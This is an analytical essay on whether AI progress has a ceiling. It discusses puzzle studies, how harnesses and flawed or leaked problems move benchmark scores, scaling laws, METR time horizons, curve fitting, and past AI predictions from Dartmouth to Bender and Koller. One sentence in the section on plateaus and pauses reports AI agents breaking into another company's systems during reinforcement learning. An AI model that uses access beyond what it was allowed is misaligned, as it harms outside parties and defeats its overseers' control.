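The dispute about tools is mostly about which claim the experiment was testing. Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, and they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to estimate the success rate reliably. Khan and colleagues let o4-mini run Python code on River Crossing with 20 pairs and a boat that holds four. Its first plan failed in its own simulation, and it switched to another that worked. GPT-4o, with the same tool, produced an invalid solution. Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, and that a teacher who asks students to solve integrals by hand wants to see their understanding, not the output of software.

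That is a fair reason to ban tools when testing what a model can work out in text. But anyone who cites the study to show that AI systems can't solve such puzzles is making a claim about a different harness, and the experiments with code are evidence against that claim.

The study also has no human comparison. Few people could write out 1,023 Hanoi moves without a mistake, so the models' failure on large towers may not distinguish them from people. The 11-move River Crossing puzzle is better evidence of a weakness, because people have solved versions of it for centuries.

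### Small errors in long tasks

If a task takes m steps and a system gets each one right with probability p, the probability of a perfect result is

$$P = p^m$$

provided that errors are independent and the system never corrects one. At 99.9% accuracy per move, ten discs give 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the probability of success:

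| Discs | Moves | Success at 99.9% per move | Success at 99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% | practically 0 |

The success rate can drop sharply as the number of discs increases, even if the model is equally good at every move. Khan and colleagues make this point and fault the Apple study for not comparing its results with a baseline that assumes constant accuracy per move.

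A constant error rate doesn't fit all the results, though. A first error around move 100 suggests about 99% accuracy per move. At that rate a model would solve only 73% of five-disc towers, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. With 12 discs, its first error came before move 50, earlier than with ten, whereas a constant error rate would put it at about the same move on average. In River Crossing, the errors began around move four. The models apparently became less accurate per move as the puzzles grew, so accumulated small errors don't fully explain the collapse.

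The formula also changes completely if the system can correct itself. Suppose a process goes wrong with probability ε at each step and, once wrong, gets back on track with probability c. In the long run, the share of time it spends in error is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + c}$$

If c is zero, the process is certain to fail eventually. If ε is 0.1% and c is 10%, it is wrong only about 1% of the time, however long it runs.

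### A million moves without an error

Five months after the Apple study, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, reported that a system built on a language model had solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that isn't a reasoning model, and gave it no tools. Their harness worked like this:

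1. For each move, it started a fresh request containing the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move.
2. The model replied with the next move and the position that would result.
3. The harness discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since such replies were more often wrong.
4. It collected replies until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.
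5. It passed the winning position to the next request.

If one wrong answer competes with the right one, and k is the lead required, the right answer wins with probability

$$P_{\text{step}} = \frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

If each vote is right 99.9% of the time (p = 0.999) and a move wins once it leads by three votes (k = 3), voting picks the wrong move about once in a billion times. In a run of just over a million moves, the chance of any error is then about 0.1%. Without voting, the chance of a perfect run would be about one in 10⁴⁵⁶.

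This calculation assumes that the model's errors on repeated attempts at the same move are independent. They weren't entirely independent, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious replies helped because it removed many of the cases in which the first two votes were both wrong.

The result refutes the claim that errors must make a language model fail after a few hundred steps, whatever software surrounds it. The model's accuracy per move hardly changed as the number of discs increased, as long as each request contained only the current position. This suggests that the failure in Apple's experiment came more from working through one long text than from the size of the tower. The comparison is imperfect because the two experiments used different models and instructions.

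Apple's narrower finding, that particular models fail when they have to write the whole solution in one answer, still holds. The system also didn't have to find a plan, because every prompt included the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues state that they tested execution and not insight, and that nobody yet knows which important tasks can be split into steps this small. An ordinary program of a dozen lines solves the same puzzle almost instantly, so the result matters only if the method also works on tasks for which no such program exists.

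### Multiplication

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on long multiplication. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes n² single-digit products, plus the additions and carries. GPT-4 got only 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right. Dziri and colleagues also trained models on many solved problems, with and without worked steps. These models did well on problems of the sizes they had practised but failed on larger ones. Dziri and colleagues inferred that the models were matching fragments of calculations from their training data and hadn't learned the procedure. They also argued mathematically that errors accumulate in such tasks, assuming that models rarely recover from a mistake.

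The following year, Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber trained GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model much smaller than GPT-4, to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. They first trained it on problems with the intermediate steps written out, then removed those steps a few at a time until the model wrote only the answer. With ordinary training, the same network couldn't get beyond four digits.

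That result shows that a transformer can multiply nine-digit numbers, and it points to training rather than the transformer design as the cause of the earlier failures. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a network that had learned in this way. It concludes that ordinary training misses the connections between distant digits, and that making the network predict running sums as it learns is enough to fix this.

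A network that multiplies nine-digit numbers may still fail at 20 digits, and the theorems about fixed numbers of layers suggest that a single pass can't handle every length. Success on familiar sizes doesn't show that a model has learned a general method, which is the observation from *Faith and Fate* that still holds. People who learn the school method can apply it to numbers of any length, given enough paper and patience, though they make mistakes too.

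### Impossible languages

Noam Chomsky and others have criticized language models on the grounds that they learn "impossible" languages, which no child could acquire, as easily as real ones. One such language would mark the plural by adding a syllable exactly four words after the verb. Linguists generally hold that human grammars depend on phrases and never on counting words. If a model learned both kinds of language equally well, its success with English would reveal little about how people learn English.

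*Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim that language models learn impossible languages as easily as ordinary ones, by training copies of GPT-2 on altered English. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence, some reversed them, and some moved a marker on the verb to a position determined by counting. The researchers measured at intervals how well each copy predicted new text in its own language. GPT-2 learned ordinary English more readily than the impossible versions, which contradicts the claim.

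The strength of the contradiction depends on which languages one looks at. Random shuffling destroys information that any learner would need, so poor results there don't show that GPT-2 shares a human preference. The languages with counting rules provide a better test, but the linguist Tim Hunter found a flaw in it. The marker came right after the verb in the possible language and several words later in the impossible one, so distance alone, rather than counting, could make the impossible language harder to learn. Hunter argues that a proper comparison needs a phrase-based rule that puts the marker just as far from the verb.

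Kallini and colleagues acknowledge two further limitations: they trained only GPT-2, and they started only from English. Later experiments with more languages produced conflicting results. In 2025 Xiulin Yang and colleagues reported that GPT-2 largely separates 12 real languages from their impossible counterparts, though not perfectly. Imry Ziv and colleagues, using a different set of languages and alterations, found that GPT-2 usually learns real and impossible languages equally easily.

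The claim is false for scrambled word lists and unsettled for the cases linguists care about most. Even if Chomsky turns out to be right about those cases, that would show that a model's inductive bias differs from a child's, not that the model is limited in what it can do with a real language.

### Scores that are too low or too high

A harness can change a score more than a new model does. ARC-AGI-3, the third version of François Chollet's benchmark, consists of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need. On one day in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave OpenAI's newest model two very different results:

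| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

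OpenAI had already complained about this effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, therefore had to work out each game again on every turn. Changing both settings raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own model, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra also show the effect.

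Both of Astra's scores are legitimate, because ARC Prize uses them to measure different things: how models compare under identical minimal conditions, and how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. Some news reports misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's launch coverage did this. Astra's comparable score was 62.7%, still a large improvement.

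ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who completed each level as its human baseline. Because this leaves out people who gave up, the baseline is probably better than the average person's performance. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize doesn't conclude that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life.

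Faulty problems can lower a benchmark score while leaked answers raise it. Each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified describes a fault in a public software project, and the model has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. By early 2026 the best score had stalled at around 81%, which might have looked like a limit on what models could do.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that one of its models, o3, didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 problems. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One required a function called get_annotation, a name that doesn't appear in the problem description. Other tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for.

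Those 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If they were all impossible to solve from the description alone, even a perfect programmer would score only about 84%, so the apparent ceiling may have been largely a property of the test. (The flaw rate among the other 362 problems is presumably lower, since OpenAI chose to audit the ones that o3 often failed.)

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting named edit_only, which the problem description didn't explicitly specify. In its chain of thought, the model recalled the setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI probed models from three companies and found that each could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions, including the wording of a comment in the code. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 problems from memory, that alone added about six percentage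 points to its score.

OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It has since audited that one as well.

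## What growth curves show about a ceiling

A score can stall because the test is faulty, as partly happened with SWE-bench Verified, but most AI scores haven't stalled for long. People who expect superintelligence soon extend the rising trends, while those who expect a ceiling reply that no exponential lasts forever. The dispute depends on whether a trend can show in advance if a limit exists.

### Two curves with the same beginning

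An exponential curve grows by the same factor in every period. An S-curve, or logistic curve, begins in almost the same way, but its growth slows as it nears a ceiling K. If both start at 1 and double each period at first, their values after t periods are

$$\text{exponential: } 2^t \qquad\qquad \text{S-curve: } \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\,2^{-t}}$$

| Periods | Exponential | S-curve with ceiling 1,000 | S-curve with ceiling 100 |
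|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After three periods, a tenfold difference in the ceiling changes the value by only about 6%. Working backwards from a measurement to the ceiling is therefore very unreliable. If x is the value after three periods, the S-curve formula gives

$$K = \frac{7x}{8 - x}$$

A reading of 7.5 implies a ceiling of 105, a reading of 7.9 implies 553, and a reading of 8 implies no ceiling. A measurement error of 5% can make a nearby ceiling look distant, even if we know the initial growth rate exactly.

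METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has this problem with its own data. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when the data cover only the left side of an S-curve, small differences in them can "yield wildly different asymptotes" (an asymptote is the level a curve approaches). An early trend is therefore compatible with a ceiling almost anywhere above the present level, or with no ceiling. In Bayes's rule, the likelihood ratio between these hypotheses stays close to 1 until the curve has climbed a good part of the way to its ceiling.

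### The floor in the scaling laws

A *scaling law* relates a model's performance to the resources used in training it, with no dates involved. The best-known one does contain a constant that looks like a limit. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted this formula to the results:

$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

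N is the number of adjustable weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. L is the *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens.

The model Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, so its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. At that loss, a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%. Ten times as many weights and ten times as much text would lower the loss to 1.81 and raise that probability to about 16%. This would take roughly 100 times as much computation and close half of the gap to 1.69, the predicted loss with unlimited weights and text.

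Increasing the number of parameters (N) or training tokens (D) cannot bring the loss below 1.69, but this is a floor on prediction error, and it comes mostly from unpredictability in the text. Even a superintelligence could not know which number follows "My hotel room is", so it would face a floor too. A system that reached the floor would be extraordinarily capable. For example, some texts state the prime factors of enormous numbers, and the best possible predictor would have to work them out.

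The loss is also an average, so a large change in ability may barely change it. Suppose one token in 1,000 is the answer to a hard problem. If the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises from 1% to 99%, its average loss falls by less than 0.005. And the formula has no term for a chain of thought, or for later training that rewards correct answers instead of imitation.

The scaling law does support a claim about diminishing returns, since each halving of the gap takes about 100 times more computation. But even small gains in accuracy can matter a lot on long tasks, as Sinha and colleagues argued in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). By the formula used for the Tower of Hanoi, a system with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to 693 steps.

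### METR's time horizons

METR measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), introduced the *50% time horizon*, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The paper found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. METR (2026) models the chance of success as

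$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

where t is the task's length in human time, h is the system's horizon, and β determines how quickly success becomes less likely on longer tasks. When t equals h, p is 50%.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
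| Claude Mythos Preview | added to the chart in May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. In March, it corrected a statistical mistake that had made recent models look somewhat better than they were.

It is easy to read too much into these numbers, as one of the main authors complained in a note for METR (2026). A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a system can work alone for two hours, or that it has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

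Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI systems barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They don't dispute the exponential trend. If anything, their finding makes recent progress more impressive, because models took 21 months to get from 4 minutes to 40, mostly in the range where difficulty barely rises, but only 14 months to get from 40 minutes to 12 hours.

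METR's measurements are weakest at the top of the scale. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and it is running out of tasks that the best models fail. Timothy Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans a factor of 13, much more than the factor of 1.6 that separates the exponential in the first table from the S-curve with a ceiling of 100 after six periods. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and its public series ends with Mythos Preview.

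This is a ceiling of the test, so it doesn't show whether the systems have one. Gary Marcus observes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the test can still measure improvement at stricter standards. Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success was only about three hours.

### An S-curve fitted to the same data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time-horizon estimates for 15 leading models, the last from November 2025. They found that growth had stopped speeding up on 6 June 2025. Their curve had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. It favours the S-curve because they fitted their curve by minimising error in the horizon itself, which gives the newest models the most weight, while METR minimised error in the horizon's logarithm.

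They don't state the curve's ceiling, but it is possible to estimate. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the point where growth stops speeding up. METR's estimates at the time were 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 137 minutes for GPT-5, released in August, so the curve was at about two hours in June and its ceiling was about four. Opus 4.6 appeared in the same month as their paper. Even the bottom of its interval, five hours, is above that ceiling. (The newer estimate uses a slightly different set of tasks, but the difference is too small to rescue the curve.)

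Their second model has held up better. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for training in step-by-step reasoning. The basic curve passed its midpoint in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was forecast to do so in June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, and METR's series ends in May, so it can't show which forecast is right.

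Ge and colleagues also prove that multiplying several S-curves with staggered midpoints produces roughly exponential growth until the last of them levels off. 

This is the most useful result in the paper, because it applies whichever curve fits best. An exponential fit implicitly assumes that new methods will keep arriving as old ones run out. They may well, but the fit isn't evidence that they will.

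### How the choice of unit changes the curve

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI's tables, GPT-4 scored about 126 points in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch estimates the recent pace at 14 points a year. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

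The index's steady rise of 14 points a year describes much the same progress as METR's exponential, though a straight line sounds much less dramatic. Five points on the index correspond to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so 14 points a year means a doubling about every 4.3 months.

A percentage score produces a third shape, an S-curve, because it cannot rise above 100%. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, and the best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. Epoch later corrected faulty problems and reduced the set from 50 to 43. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September 2026. Scores on this test must now level off, but that ceiling comes from the percentage scale and has nothing to do with the limits of machine mathematics.

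A plateau is more informative if it happens in the middle of the scale, while many solvable problems remain, and if it appears on several unrelated tests at once.

### Reasons to expect a slowdown

The better arguments for a slowdown are based on what has been driving the curves. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's supply of AI computing has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022. That growth was possible because of two reserves that can be used up only once: existing production of close to 100 million graphics chips a year, which factories could switch to AI chips, and huge amounts of text already in digital form.

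Electricity supply would make another 1,000-fold increase difficult. The New Carlisle data centre draws about one gigawatt. A site with 1,000 times its computing power, built from the same chips, would need about a terawatt, nearly a third of the world's average electricity generation. More efficient chips would need less, and physics allows chips to become much more efficient, so electricity affects the cost and pace of progress but doesn't set a fundamental limit.

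Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a shortage of text would limit even an infinitely large model. If training data stays at 1.4 trillion tokens, the model's loss can't fall below 1.69 + 0.163, which leaves about two thirds of the gap between Chinchilla's loss and the formula's minimum of 1.69. Developers can partly avoid this limit in subjects like formal mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and a model can generate its own practice material. This is much harder in subjects where nobody can easily check answers.

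*METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 based on how companies divide their computing budgets. Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results, used to take a tiny share. A company that spends 1% of its budget on reinforcement learning can expand it fiftyfold by raising that share to 50%. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole budget.

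The philosopher Toby Ord emphasises the cost of running models. A company pays for training once, but when better results come from longer chains of thought, somebody pays for the extra computation each time the model is run. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". METR has tried to measure what such spending buys. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six models each had up to $10,000 to speed up the training of a small language model. Each one-percent improvement costs about $2,500 when people do the work. The two best models achieved 1% and 1.5%, and beyond a budget of at most $3,300, people were more cost-effective. The estimate of human costs is very uncertain, and stronger models have since appeared.

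The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find the same pattern across the whole field. According to the summary of their work in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, progress has sped up, but each unit of it costs more than the last. Such a trend can continue as long as investors keep paying for it, and the capabilities curve alone doesn't show how long that will be.

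### Two readings of OpenAI's research tasks

The most direct evidence for a slowdown seemed to come from OpenAI's records of how its own researchers use AI agents. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist Ramez Naam used these records to estimate the length of research task that agents complete without help 80% of the time. His estimate was roughly 15 minutes, and it hardly changed between January and July. Extrapolating from the Epoch index would have given about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol.

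In November OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours had doubled between March and October. That looks like a contradiction, but both can be true. In METR's formula, each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of success by a constant. Applying this to OpenAI's figures gives a rough estimate of the horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
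|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

By this estimate, the 50% horizon was doubling about every five months while the 80% horizon barely changed. Agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. The lower half of the table is fragile because it extrapolates from only two figures per month. OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents.

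Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also gives 16 minutes for OpenAI in November, after adjusting for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, and about nine minutes for Google. Naam concludes that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He seems to be right about reliability, since real tasks are messier than METR's. But a large gap between tests and real work isn't a ceiling, and success rates on longer tasks are still rising.

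### A plateau or a pause

A flat growth curve may show a *plateau* or a *pause*. In a plateau, performance stops rising even though developers keep adding computation, data and new methods. In a pause, it stops rising because developers have stopped adding these or stopped releasing the results. For example, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning in 2026 after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, 2026).

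A chart of performance against dates looks flat during both a plateau and a pause. A chart of performance against training computation distinguishes them, because on a plateau new models appear further to the right but no higher, while in a pause no new points appear. Growth along an S-curve also slows gradually. The S-curve with a ceiling of 100 grows by a factor of 1.9 in its fourth period, 1.6 in its sixth and 1.3 in its eighth, whereas a pause can stop growth suddenly and end just as suddenly.

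Even a real plateau may reflect the limits of only one method. Ge and colleagues recall that many researchers thought capabilities were levelling off before companies began training models to reason in late 2024. To support a claim about AI in general, the plateau would have to appear at several companies that use different methods, on tests with plenty of solvable tasks left, while computation grew perhaps tenfold, though it would still only show a limit on the methods tried by then.

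A growth curve based only on public models may miss faster progress in unreleased ones. TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that public models alone could suggest an almost unchanged rate of progress. METR had access to Anthropic's internal models for a report it published on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration, and attributes most of it to AI's help with the research.

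METR also saw no sign of a shortage of ideas, computation or data that would stop progress within 12 months. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR has little confidence in this conclusion, having changed its mind several times during the investigation. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't yet plot performance against computation themselves.

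## The record of past predictions

When measurements can't show where a curve is heading, people fall back on expert judgement. Experts have been predicting the future of AI since 1950, so we can check how well they have done.

### Ninety-five dates

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute searched the online literature and collected 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and colleagues analysed the dates and found them little better than random guesses. Among dates up to 2100, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. If the experts knew something about the date, their predictions should agree with one another more than the non-experts' do.

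Over a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The predictions that have already failed show the same pattern. Someone who predicts it "in about 20 years" in 1960, in 1980 and again in 2000 is basing the estimate on little besides the current date.

Psychologists who study expert judgement have found that its quality depends mostly on the kind of task. Experts do well when they repeat a task often and quickly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Neither sceptics nor enthusiasts get that kind of practice when they make predictions about human-level AI.

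The failed predictions of when AGI would arrive are good evidence that people can't predict its timing, but very weak evidence that AGI is impossible, because guesses this poor would have failed whether or not a limit exists.

### Dartmouth and Dreyfus

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten people spend two months in the summer of 1956 studying artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They expected a significant advance on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves.

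Armstrong and colleagues argue that this would have looked like the most reliable prediction available. Shannon had founded information theory, Rochester had designed IBM's first mass-produced computer, and the proposal divided the problem sensibly into parts. But the work took decades longer than they expected. (Strictly, "a significant advance" has no threshold, so a generous judge could still pass them.)

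Early computer researchers had often turned hard problems into simple models that worked, and they assumed they could do the same with language. Computers could already do calculations that only very able people could do, so parsing English, which any child can manage, didn't look harder, but it turned out to be much harder. The IBM 701 had about nine kilobytes of memory, so anyone who expected human abilities from it was also assuming that most of what the brain does is unnecessary for those abilities.

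Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, checked the promises of artificial intelligence research against its results in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. By 1965 the chess program that Simon had written with two colleagues had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Five American government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on machine translation and had mainly learned how complicated language is. In several areas, Dreyfus saw quick success with the easy part of a problem, followed by a stall.

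His explanation was that a chess player first "zeroes in" on a promising part of the board, without listing the alternatives, and only then counts out possible moves. Programs could only count out moves, and the number of continuations grows exponentially. He thought people cope with ambiguous sentences in a similar way, by settling only as much of the meaning as they need.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that Dreyfus was often right, and for the right reasons. Comparing him with the Dartmouth organisers is unfair to them, though, because he had ten years of results that they couldn't have had. A fairer comparison is with Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who had most of the same results in 1963 and still called the forecast for research on human thinking "most encouraging". Dreyfus did better because he measured progress against what researchers had promised, while they measured it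 against where the field had started.

Dreyfus did worse when he inferred a limit from this record. He classified ordinary language, riddles and the recognition of distorted patterns as "totally intractable" for digital computers, expected them to make only modest progress in chess and Go, and wrote that "the boundary is near". Deep Blue became the best chess player in the world mostly by searching through possible moves on a scale he hadn't thought feasible. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program running on digital chips, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. It used neural networks to pick out promising moves and a search to check them, which is close to Dreyfus's own account of how people play.

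Seymour Papert had identified this mistake in his hostile 1968 reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, where he accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that none could. A year later, Papert and Minsky misjudged many-layered perceptrons in much the same way.

### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician in Jerusalem, was probably the only person in the world working more than half-time on machine translation in 1952. Eight years later he decided that its main goal was out of reach. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, builds the case on a story about little John, who is looking for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or a playpen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable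 program" would let a computer choose the right meaning. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A good translator has to choose the right sense of each ambiguous word.
2. Some of these choices depend on knowledge of the world. Here, readers know that a toy box fits into a playpen and not into a writing pen.
3. A machine with this knowledge would need a universal encyclopedia and the ability to draw conclusions from it, since the facts people know are endless. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on.
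4. No machine can have all this, so fully automatic translation can't match a qualified human translator.

Bar-Hillel's first two steps were right, and many of his colleagues had overlooked the second. In 1949, the mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested that a program could determine a word's meaning by looking at enough of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for readers who already know about the world.

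The argument fails at its last step. Bar-Hillel's evidence was that nobody had seriously proposed such a machine, which doesn't show that nobody could. He was also inconsistent. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), the survey to which he attached the demonstration, makes the narrower claim that machines unable to learn would never consistently produce high-quality translations. That claim has held up well. Systems built from handwritten rules never reached the standard he had in mind, and the ones that came closer learned from examples.

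His claim can be tested on the pen passage itself and on unfamiliar sentences. Current language models translate "pen" in the passage with the French word for a playpen, but the passage has been famous for decades and discussions of it may be in their training data, so unfamiliar sentences are a better test. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a set of puzzles like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where the task is to identify which object is too big. The best program in a 2016 contest got 58% right, barely above chance. By 2019 neural networks got about 90% right.

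The broad part of the claim is about quality. Bar-Hillel (1962) repeated that machines would "never approach" the standard of the average qualified translator, who makes mistakes, even for scientific texts. In 2018 Microsoft reported that its system matched professional translators on Chinese news. Other researchers then showed raters whole articles instead of single sentences, and the raters preferred the human versions. Language models have improved a great deal since then. The claim may still be true of every existing system for languages with little written text, but it is probably false by now for common languages and ordinary prose, and a single language pair is enough to refute "never".

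### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made a similar claim about language models. They call the marks and sounds of a language its *form*. *Meaning* is a relation between expressions and something outside language:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

E is the set of expressions, I is the set of *communicative intents* that speakers use expressions to convey, and M is the set of pairs matching expressions to intents. To understand an expression is to get from it to the intent. A system that only learns to predict text receives expressions without the paired intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn M, however much text it is trained on.

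"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well, and when A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can praise the idea without giving itself away. But when a bear chases A and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus has no idea what she is talking about.

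If meaning is a relation to things outside language, and the learner has access only to language, the conclusion is close to true by definition. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that the argument alone makes no prediction about tasks that take place entirely in language. The argument also implies little about models with further kinds of training.

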